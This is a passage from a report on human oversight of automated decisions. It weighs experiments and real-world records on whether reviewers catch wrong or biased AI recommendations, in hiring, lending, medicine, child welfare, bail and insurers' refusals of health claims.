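The three-level signal did no better than the full probability, only as well, unlike the yes-or-no signal in the loan experiment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky point out that the loan specialists knew nothing that the model didn't, while participants in their own experiment could add information it lacked. Fact-checking by members of the public also differs from lending by professionals, so the two experiments do not establish a general rule about how much detail to show.

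The benefit of keeping people involved depends on how good the model is. In an August 2026 revision of their paper, the researchers projected what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller one than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. The researchers based this projection on how people had responded to GPT-4o's predictions and did not rerun the experiment with the newer model.

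For an insurer, dividing cases creates a legal problem, because refusals that the model issued alone would be solely automated decisions. Relying on the model's own confidence to sort the cases is also a practical weakness. Under the cut-offs from the fact-checking experiment, a confidence of 78% would have let the model decide Amsel's claim alone, and the telephone call would have played no part. Those cut-offs suit one task and one model, but any such rule removes the reviewer from cases where the model is confident but wrong because it lacks a fact.

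Letting the model decide some cases alone could improve privacy. In the earlier count, a model that received five fields and a reviewer who read all 12 produced 17 field views per case. If the model decides half the cases alone, the reviewer opens only half the files and the average falls to 11, slightly below the 12 field views of a reviewer working without a model. The model still receives five fields for every case, because it has to process each one to decide who should handle it.

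### Restricting the model was not the treatment

These experiments isolate causes of error well. The researchers randomly assigned which radiologists saw a history or a prediction, so differences in skill cannot explain the results. They also had the right answer, or an expert judgement in its place, for every case, including those a real organisation would never check.

These experiments are less informative about the decision a privacy officer usually faces, which is whether to give the model fewer fields. The radiology experiment changed what the reviewer knew and kept the model's inputs fixed. The loan and fact-checking experiments changed what people learned about the model's output. In the house-price experiment, the researchers built a fuller model, which scored 80.6% for accuracy against 69.8% for the restricted one, but no participant worked with it. People made up for some of what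 the restricted model lacked, but they might have predicted prices better still with the fuller model, so the experiment cannot show how the restriction affected the final decision.

None of the experiments measured privacy exposure. The radiologists who read clinical histories made slightly better diagnoses, but the researchers did not count how many people had access to each record or test what a radiologist without the history could infer about it. They had removed identifying details from the histories for the experiment, which a hospital cannot do as thoroughly for its own patients because doctors need to know whom they are treating.

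## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

The case for human review is strongest when the model is wrong and the person notices. Average accuracy across all cases reveals little about how often this happens, because it mixes good advice with bad. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from September of that year, lists assumptions about oversight that the regulator considers flawed. Some depend on the organisation, such as whether staff really have the authority to overrule a system, and are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Experiments can test four of them:

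- automation does not influence human judgement;
- a person and a machine work better together than either does alone;
- explanations improve oversight;
- oversight can make up for a system's defects.

An experiment has to count the correct recommendations that reviewers reject as well as the wrong ones they catch. Suppose a model is right on 85 of 100 disability claims, and a case manager overturns 10 of the 15 wrong recommendations but also 20 of the 85 right ones. He has caught two-thirds of the model's errors, yet only 75 claims are decided correctly, ten fewer than if he had accepted every recommendation.

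### The baseline from 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. They compared each combination of people and AI with whichever did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. It tended to do better than this baseline when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Combinations also had worse results on tasks that involved choosing between options, as a claims decision does, than on tasks that involved creating something.

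People with AI help still did better on average than people without it, so an insurer whose case managers used to work unaided could gain from adding a model, even if the model alone would be more accurate than the two together. But the meta-analysis undermines the claim that adding a person to a good model improves its results.

In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, dividing cases between people and the model was more accurate than either alone, so the losses depend partly on asking people to combine their judgement with the model's on every case. Researchers have also begun to test whether reviewers pass on a model's bias, which average accuracy can hide. As models improve, the AI alone is more accurate than people on more tasks. On those tasks, people and AI together tend to be less accurate than the AI alone, unless the reviewer has information the model lacks.

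### Two versions of a model for hiring and lending

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The experiment was designed to study discrimination, but it also tests what happens to final decisions when an organisation gives a model fewer data fields.

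The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, a task that stood in for job performance. Each also received a loan of 100 points that grew to 300, and decided how much to give back to the lender.

The researchers then trained models to predict these results. One version used six fields: age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The other left out gender and nationality. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the peer-reviewed paper on the experiment, calls the six-field version "generic" and the four-field version "fair". Leaving out the two fields reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5% for lending and from 91.3% to 84.5% for hiring.

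Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants. 460 worked without a model, 474 had the four-field version and 477 had the six-field version. Everyone could see all six fields, so those with the four-field version had two facts about each applicant that the model lacked. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told the professionals which version they had, and warned those with the six-field version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Pay depended partly on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

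The professionals made little use of either version of the model. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair version than the biased one.

| Average result | No model | Four-field model | Six-field model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid by the applicants the professionals chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
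| Lending: points repaid by the applicants the model recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: correct sums by the applicants the professionals chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums by the applicants the model recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without a model, the professionals did about as well as random choice would have, and neither version of the model improved their results. Restricting the model made its recommendations worse, but this hardly affected the final decisions because the professionals mostly ignored the advice. If an insurer's case managers relied on the model more, the restriction would probably make their decisions worse.

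The table may overstate how good the models were, because the researchers trained them on the results of the same people the professionals were choosing among. The researchers acknowledge that, without a separate test set, they may have overestimated how well the models would work on new applicants.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this pattern, called automation neglect in this report, as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Yet the biased version influenced who was chosen.

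Without a model, the professionals leaned slightly towards women. Being a woman raised an applicant's chance of selection by 4.2 percentage points, so a woman would be chosen over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. This lean disappeared among professionals with the four-field model. The paper reports that it became a lean against women among those with the six-field model, which strongly favoured men. Gaudeul and colleagues are more cautious in the longer report, where they write that both versions of the model reduced the disadvantage men faced and that the switch to a bias against women occurred among male professionals.

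The six-field model also favoured Germans, and professionals who used it chose fewer Italians. The four-field model did not receive applicants' nationality, but German professionals who used it could still see it and still preferred German applicants.

Advice that people mostly ignored could still reverse a bias because the original lean was only about four points, and the strongest recommendations shifted choices by about five. A compliance officer who saw reviewers depart from the model in 45% of such cases would probably conclude that they were thinking independently, and would miss this effect.

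Asking the reviewers would not have revealed it either. Professionals with the biased version rated their model no less fair than the others rated theirs, although the researchers had told them how it worked. People who said they relied on the model did not follow it more often. The reviewers' own preferences mattered about as much with either version of the model as with none.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with seven of them. Most saw their job as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its rules. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. There were too few volunteers to establish how common these views are, but their comments suggest why a warning about discrimination might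 have little effect on someone who thinks fairness is the employer's responsibility.

Several interviewees also wanted more information, such as a CV, or whether a loan applicant was married or lived in social housing. They believed they could judge individual cases better than a model. The experiment gave them almost no chance to show this, because gender and nationality were the only facts any model lacked. Using some of the information they asked for would also risk discrimination.

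### Biased advice about job applicants

In a more recent American experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 online participants to shortlist applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white, the other two qualified applicants were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and memberships of student and community groups indicated race, and the researchers had checked that the four qualified CVs were similar in quality.

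Each participant did one round without recommendations, then three rounds in random order with balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the preferences that three real language models showed when ranking CVs. Because participants had to choose three applicants, those who avoided the unqualified one chose a majority of one race. The table gives the estimated chance that this majority was white.

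| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Recommended only the white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Recommended only the other group | 9% | 14% |

Under moderate bias, participants favoured white applicants at a rate that was not statistically significantly different from the model's. They resisted severe bias only slightly. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were strongly affected. For high-status jobs, recommending only the non-white applicants lowered these participants' chance of choosing mostly white applicants by about 45 percentage points.

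Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people cannot adequately identify and correct such biases, and that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people readily let a recommendation settle a close call. The four qualified applicants were equally good, so following the model never meant rejecting a better one. Each participant also saw recommendations in only three rounds, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. The narrower finding is still worrying, because discrimination in close calls is hard to prove in any one case.

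The same difference helps explain why the European professionals followed their models so much less. Their applicants differed in age, education and income, and the professionals had opinions about all three. The American participants saw four similar CVs and had little to tell them apart except the recommendation. A single figure for how often people follow AI would therefore be meaningless without a description of the choice they faced.

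### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports a more favourable result from real recruitment. The study covered 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the system recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could consult this list before doing their own search, or skip it. The company hid candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender from the recruiters.

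Kaya and Bogers measured, as a ratio, how likely a woman in the database was to be contacted relative to a man. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a ratio below 1 means women were less likely to be contacted.

| How candidates were selected | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The model's top recommendations, with no human selection | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who consulted the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
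| – contacts they chose from the list | 0.791 |
| – contacts they found afterwards by searching | 0.876 |

Recruiters who consulted the model contacted a more balanced group than either the model or unaided recruiters would have. From the model's list, they selected a more balanced group than its top candidates. The researchers believe that closer attention leads to fairer selection. The ratio rose from the candidates recruiters saw to those whose CVs they opened, and again to those they contacted.

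However, recruiters chose for themselves whether to use the list for each vacancy, often according to its difficulty and industry, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. The data suggests some difference, since the model's own top recommendations were slightly more balanced for vacancies where recruiters consulted the list (0.710) than for all vacancies (0.699). The kind of job may therefore account for part of the apparent gain from combining recruiters and the model.

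A ratio closer to 1 also doesn't prove that recruiters caught errors. The measure compares the people contacted with everyone available in the database, rather than with the people qualified for a particular job. Because Jobindex hid gender, it is unclear how recruiters could have corrected an imbalance on purpose, unless they guessed gender from the rest of the CV. The model may have learned its own imbalance from the period before the company hid names and photos from recruiters in 2021.

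### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments test more directly whether reviewers catch errors, because researchers can deliberately give doctors wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this kind with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

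Doctors who received the original advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received the altered advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they could choose whether to use the advice.

The trial shows that many trained doctors missed the errors. It had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors who received faulty advice did worse than they would have unaided. It also doesn't measure the overall value of GPT-4o, which depends on how often its advice is wrong in normal use.

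The EDPS cites two older experiments that had similar results. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, at every level of experience. In a 2021 study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in written cases. Wrong recommendations led to worse choices when they came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand.

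These doctors gave bad advice too much weight, whereas the radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiment gave the model too little weight on average. The same reviewer can underuse a model across hundreds of cases and still follow it in the few where it is badly wrong. Telling reviewers to trust the model more, or less, would correct one of these faults and worsen the other, so the proposed remedies mostly try to make reviewers more selective about when to trust it.

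### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to have the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the system's recommendation. The EDPS suggests this for non-urgent tasks and argues that it can reduce automation bias. The organisation can also compare the first judgement with the final decision to see how often the recommendation changed the reviewer's mind.

People who decide before seeing the advice do not necessarily use it well. Radiologists who first read each chest X-ray unaided benefited about as little from the model's predictions as the others did, and the online workers who first answered alone still gave the language model's advice too little weight. Reviewers who have committed to an answer may defend it against both good and bad advice.

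The procedure may still suit cases where the reviewer has to go and find side information. Ruth Amsel's case manager would have to telephone her and form a view before seeing a confident refusal that could discourage him from calling. His recorded judgement would also give the insurer evidence of human involvement in claims where he ends up agreeing with the model. The procedure is slower, though, because a reviewer who must judge every claim from scratch can't use the recommendation to save time.

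### Explanations

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers spot bad reasoning. The EDPS cites research in which explanations were most useful when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple and people had an incentive to be right. It also cites research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much. In the antidepressant experiment, simple explanations were the harmful ones.

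These findings are easier to reconcile if explanations are useful when the reviewer can check them. If the AI says "Refuse, because the job is light work", the case manager can verify the reason with a telephone call. He has no practical way to test "Refuse, because similar claimants recovered quickly" against Amsel's file, although that explanation is just as simple.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment received a grade for every characteristic, but the grades did not lead them to use the model well or stop the biased version from influencing them. Gaudeul and colleagues say the grades also gave people the false impression that the models judged each characteristic separately and added up the results. Several interviewees then criticised AI for missing how the characteristics interact, although the models could account for these interactions.

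### Training on errors

The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures during training, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. By contrast, a general warning about bias made no visible difference to how the European professionals treated the biased model.

In the trial in Pakistan, 20 hours of general training did not protect the doctors from the altered advice, which limits what organisations can expect from such training. But every doctor had the same training, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

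Wilson and colleagues tested a brief intervention in which some participants took an implicit association test before choosing applicants rather than afterwards. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that the intervention reduced bias by 13%, but the results in Wilson and colleagues' paper are less definite. Applicants who did not fit the stereotype gained about 13% in some comparisons, and the effect of task order differed between high-status and low-status jobs. None of the direct comparisons between the two orders was statistically significant. The intervention is worth testing again, but an employer would be unwise to rely on it yet.

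### Planted test cases

To keep screeners alert when real threats are rare, airport security software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS proposes the same approach for people who oversee automated decisions. It gives no results from a trial in which reviewers of AI recommendations faced planted errors in their normal work, so the case for the approach rests mainly on analogy. The medical experiments, which included deliberately wrong advice, do show that planted errors can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes.

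An insurer would need many such tests to estimate one reviewer's detection rate precisely. If a case manager catches seven planted errors out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for his true rate runs from about 35% to 93%. If he catches seventy out of a hundred, it narrows to between 60% and 79%. The insurer would also have to check whether he rejects more sound recommendations, because someone who expects planted errors may catch more of them just by overriding more often.

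Planted cases are especially hard to use when access is split. The error in Amsel's claim was visible only because she mentioned the lorries on the telephone. A false claim file can contain a contradictory letter, but a phone call would require the insurer to hire someone to play the claimant. Most planted tests would therefore measure whether reviewers notice errors on paper, and leave out the side information that is supposed to justify having reviewers.

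In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people in four small workshops 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the system's known weaknesses. The researchers did not measure how many errors participants caught, but an insurer could apply the idea by concentrating its planted errors and its reviewers' time on the kinds of claim where the model fails most.

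### Whether real reviewers would do better

Defenders of human review can reply that people in experiments have little at stake, may lack experience and often get no feedback, while real reviewers answer for their decisions and learn from them. This is hard to test directly because real cases are confidential. HCAMag quotes Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the American hiring experiment, as saying that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible". The Jobindex study was possible because one of its two researchers worked for the company.

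Experiments with professionals partly answer the objection. Wrong suggestions about mammograms misled radiologists at every level of experience, and altered advice on diagnosis misled trained doctors. In the American hiring experiment, people who had hired or managed staff were no more resistant to bias than those who had not.

The Joint Research Centre experiment is weaker evidence on whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations than its sample of 1,411 professionals suggests. About 44% had more than five years' experience, but recruitment work doesn't teach people to guess from a stranger's age and income how many sums that person can do in five minutes. This may be why the professionals did no better than chance. They also earned only a few euros from the experiment. Their tendency to side with their employer may be a better guide to real work than their accuracy.

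Higher stakes do not necessarily make reviewers more careful. An employer can discipline someone for a bad override, but it can also set deadlines that limit the time for review. Jobindex instructs its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy during busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers suggest this as a reason the gender balance varied from month to month.

Reviewers outside the laboratory also often get poor feedback. Jobindex's recruiters got no reply from 71% of the candidates they contacted, and the company does not learn who was hired. Case managers usually learn of a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals.

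In one respect, experiments may overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. Researchers need enough errors to measure, so the doctors in Pakistan who received altered advice got a wrong recommendation in half of their cases. Errors in working systems are usually much rarer, and the EDPS warns that vigilance declines over time when obvious failures seldom occur. A case manager who has just seen forty sound recommendations may read the next one less carefully than a doctor whose six cases included three mistakes.

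## Records from child welfare, courts, health insurance and hiring

Records of real decisions avoid the objection that people in experiments have little at stake, because the reviewers were doing their own jobs, with their usual workload, and their decisions had consequences. Such records can also contain mistakes that no researcher could ethically introduce. But nobody chose at random which cases the model would influence, and for many decisions nobody ever learns the right answer.

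### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether to screen in each report, which means sending a social worker to visit the family. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that scores most reports from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a fault had been producing wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether workers notice when a model is wrong.

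The model draws on records from several public agencies about everyone connected with a report, including their child welfare history, public benefits, criminal justice involvement and behavioural health. It estimates how likely the authorities are to place each child outside the home and how likely someone is to report the child again. The worker sees the highest score any child in the family receives on either measure. The worker also has the caller's account, which the model lacks, and can open the agency records directly. Those records contain hundreds of data fields, so the county wanted a summary.

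If any child scores 18 or more for placement, the screen labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves. Workers investigated 66% of the reports with this label and around 30% of those with the lowest scores.

The fault arose because some of the database queries that fed the model wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long child welfare history could be scored as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers saw. Their data covered 11,802 reports on which workers were free to decide. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high.

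The table covers reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15. Workers treated reports with similar displayed scores very differently depending on whether the score was too low.

| Displayed score | Share investigated | Share of investigated families who then received services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the fault wrongly produced a mandatory label, they still investigated 57% of the families, compared with 45% of all reports.

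The workers could correct low scores because the county's records system still held the right history. The model and the workers normally shared this data, but the fault had turned it into side information that only the workers had. If the county had hidden the model's inputs from its workers to protect families' privacy, they would have had only the call to rely on. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who started later would do as well.

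This is the best evidence from a working system that reviewers can catch a model's errors, but it has gaps. The recalculated score is only what the model would have estimated from correct inputs, and a social worker's decision to offer services is also a judgement. The recalculation also used later versions of the records, in which details such as the suspected abuser's identity may have changed. An investigation can cause such changes, which would make the workers look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

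The effect of the displayed score is also unclear. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same proportion whether the displayed score was high or low, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. Yet that proportion had risen from 58% to 71% when the county introduced the tool. Perhaps having the tool made workers read high-risk families' records more carefully in general, but a before-and-after comparison cannot confirm that.

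The share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%, and the share that involved a family with an open case rose from 19% to 23%. The county was investigating the same proportion of reports as before, so its workers were apparently somewhat better at choosing which reports to investigate. There was no comparison county without the tool.

The findings on racial disparities depend on what the workers' decisions are compared with. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool arrived, and found that investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues later compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and concluded that the workers reduced the racial disparities in its recommendations. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities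 in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) follows up on that work. Both results can be true, because workers may have offset most of the disparity the tool would have added. A smaller gap in investigation rates does not show that the county investigated the right families.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

In the American bail system, a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail until the case ends. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 of these decisions, made by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

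The algorithm is a simple points system that scores two risks from 1 to 6, the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court and the risk that they will be arrested for a new crime. It uses the defendant's age, criminal record, current charges and status, such as being on parole. It recommends detention if the score for new crime is 6.

The judge receives a report with the scores, the recommendation and every factor behind them. The report also contains facts that the algorithm does not use, including race, gender, home address, a detailed description of the charges and any concerns a pretrial officer noted. In one example, the algorithm recommended releasing a homeless defendant with a requirement to report in person. The officer recommended a harsher decision, citing signs of mental illness and a threat to others. Judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which generally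 lasted less than five minutes.

| Algorithm's recommendation | Share of cases | How often judges overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 84% | 12% |
| Detain | 16% | 54% |
| All cases | 100% | 18% |

These judges clearly did not rubber-stamp the recommendations. It is harder to tell whether their overrides helped, because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

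### The selective labels problem

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them miss court or commit a new offence. An algorithm that also released 800 would choose 700 of the same people, including 90 of those 120. The other 100 it released would be people the judge detained.

If none of those 100 would have caused trouble, the algorithm's total would be 90, which is better than the judge's. If all of them would have, its total would be 190, which is far worse. The two totals would be equal if 30 of them would have caused trouble, but the court's records don't show how many actually would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or "label", exists only for people whom an earlier decision selected.

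The problem is severe in the bail data that Angelova and colleagues studied. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how favorable an assumption is made about the detained defendants, from the best to the worst.

The researchers narrowed the range by using the court's rota. Defendants who arrived on comparable shifts came before different judges more or less by chance, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the behavior of those defendants after release suggests what the people detained by stricter judges would have done.

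Suppose that, among defendants below some score, 14% of those released by judges with an 80% release rate cause trouble, as do 16% of those released by judges with a 90% release rate. Extending this trend to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 18% for the whole group. Angelova and colleagues repeated this calculation at many scores and compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Matching the release rate prevents a strict judge from looking skilful merely because they released few defendants.

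The method assumes that the line can safely be extended and that judges are trying only to prevent missed court dates and new crimes. The second assumption is unusually reasonable here, because the law in this city forbids judges from considering anything else. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes.

### What the better judges did with side information

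On average, judges' overrides made decisions worse. Their decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in age, other demographics, political affiliation and years of experience. They also overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants, so an administrator could not have told the two groups apart by override rates alone. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

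Angelova and colleagues then examined whether side information explained the gap. They built a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions from how those judges usually treated the facts available to the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed the algorithm's predictions of their decisions, which suggests they used helpful side information. The weaker judges did worse than the predictions of theirs, so whatever else influenced them was mostly noise.

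The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the concerns that pretrial officers flagged, which predict more. They were also much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they gave demographic factors such as race far more importance than the better judges did. The better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, and more often set conditions such as treatment or counselling. These findings are suggestive, because judges weren't randomly assigned to consider different facts.

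This finding weakens the argument that the reviewer's knowledge justifies an access split. Every judge had the side information, but only about one in ten used it well enough to beat the algorithm. The city couldn't reserve discretion for the best judges either, because the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them reliably. However, the judges rarely learned much from defendants in person, so a reviewer who holds a real conversation, as Ruth Amsel's case manager did, might have better information.

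Recommendations can also change how risky a decision feels. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes how risky particular choices are for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone against advice may expect more of the blame if the release goes badly.

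Elections have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little, so the added public scrutiny did not help these judges use the algorithm better.

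### Refusals at Cigna and UnitedHealth

The public knows much less about reviewers at American health insurers. Most of the information comes from lawsuits, where one side's description of a system is an allegation until a court tests it.

A lawsuit in California alleges that Cigna's PxDx system let the company's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second, the shortest review time in dispute (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). At that speed, no doctor could have read a patient's file, so any side information in it would have been useless. Cigna said in 2023 that the system checks billing codes to speed up payment for routine treatment, and that it does not deny care because it runs after treatment. A refusal could still leave the patient with a bill. Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026.

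The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a tool built by the company's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. UnitedHealth uses it for patients in skilled nursing facilities who are members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the public insurance for older Americans. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth stopped paying after about 19 days, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

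The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth calls this a "faulty premise" and denies that the tool makes coverage decisions, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The court left that question for later, so it has made no finding on how often staff departed from the tool's estimate or whether they were right to do so.

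The complaint's most famous figure, a 90% error rate, comes from the allegation that about 90% of refusals were reversed when patients appealed, although only about 0.2% of patients did so. Among 100,000 refused patients, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no appeal result for the other 99,800. The share of wrongful refusals could then be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, which would make 90% too high for refusals in general, but many sick people with strong cases never appeal.

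Potter reports that across all private Medicare plans in 2023, insurers refused 3.2 million requests, patients appealed about 12% of those refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Insurers therefore reversed at least 9.6% of all refusals. Some reversals may have resulted from new medical evidence, and the figures include refusals that involved no AI.

There is more direct evidence of pressure on staff. Potter describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. Staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average of many stays, staff would have more room in each one, but it would still discourage overrides that mostly lengthen care.

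The court also cites an October 2024 report from a Senate investigation as confirming that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This deserves an explanation, but it does not show how many refusals were wrong, or whether the tool, the new subsidiary or another change in policy caused the increase.

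The lawsuit may eventually resolve some of these questions. In February 2025, UnitedHealth failed to have the whole case dismissed, as Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports. The surviving claims concern whether the company broke its promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's development, its internal AI review board, and how it assessed and paid the staff who made care recommendations. The company does not have to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code, so the case may never reveal exactly which facts the model used.

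The court has not yet ruled on the merits. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and the case is expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

### Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approval

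In January 2026 the US government brought this kind of review into traditional Medicare, where doctors had seldom needed permission before treating a patient. Its WISeR pilot requires advance approval for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. Federal officials say prior approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous", according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

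Private companies run the reviews, each with its own model. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that CMS, the agency in charge of Medicare, and one of the companies declined to explain the logic of that company's algorithm. What data the models receive, and what else their reviewers can see, is therefore mostly unknown. CMS requires a clinician to review every refusal but does not require the same check for approvals. The requirement protects patients from wrongful refusals but does little to catch wasteful treatment that the software approves.

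The companies' pay gives them a reason to refuse requests. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that they receive a share of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim, and lose the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. So a company loses its fee when a clinician overturns a refusal before it goes out. CMS also cuts the pay of companies with low quality scores, but only by 5–10%, according to EFF, a digital rights group that sued for the pilot's records.

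Those records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. EFF's account doesn't include how often clinicians disagreed with the software. A high refusal rate may mean poor review, but CMS chose these services because it considered them prone to waste, so the pilot was meant to increase refusals somewhat.

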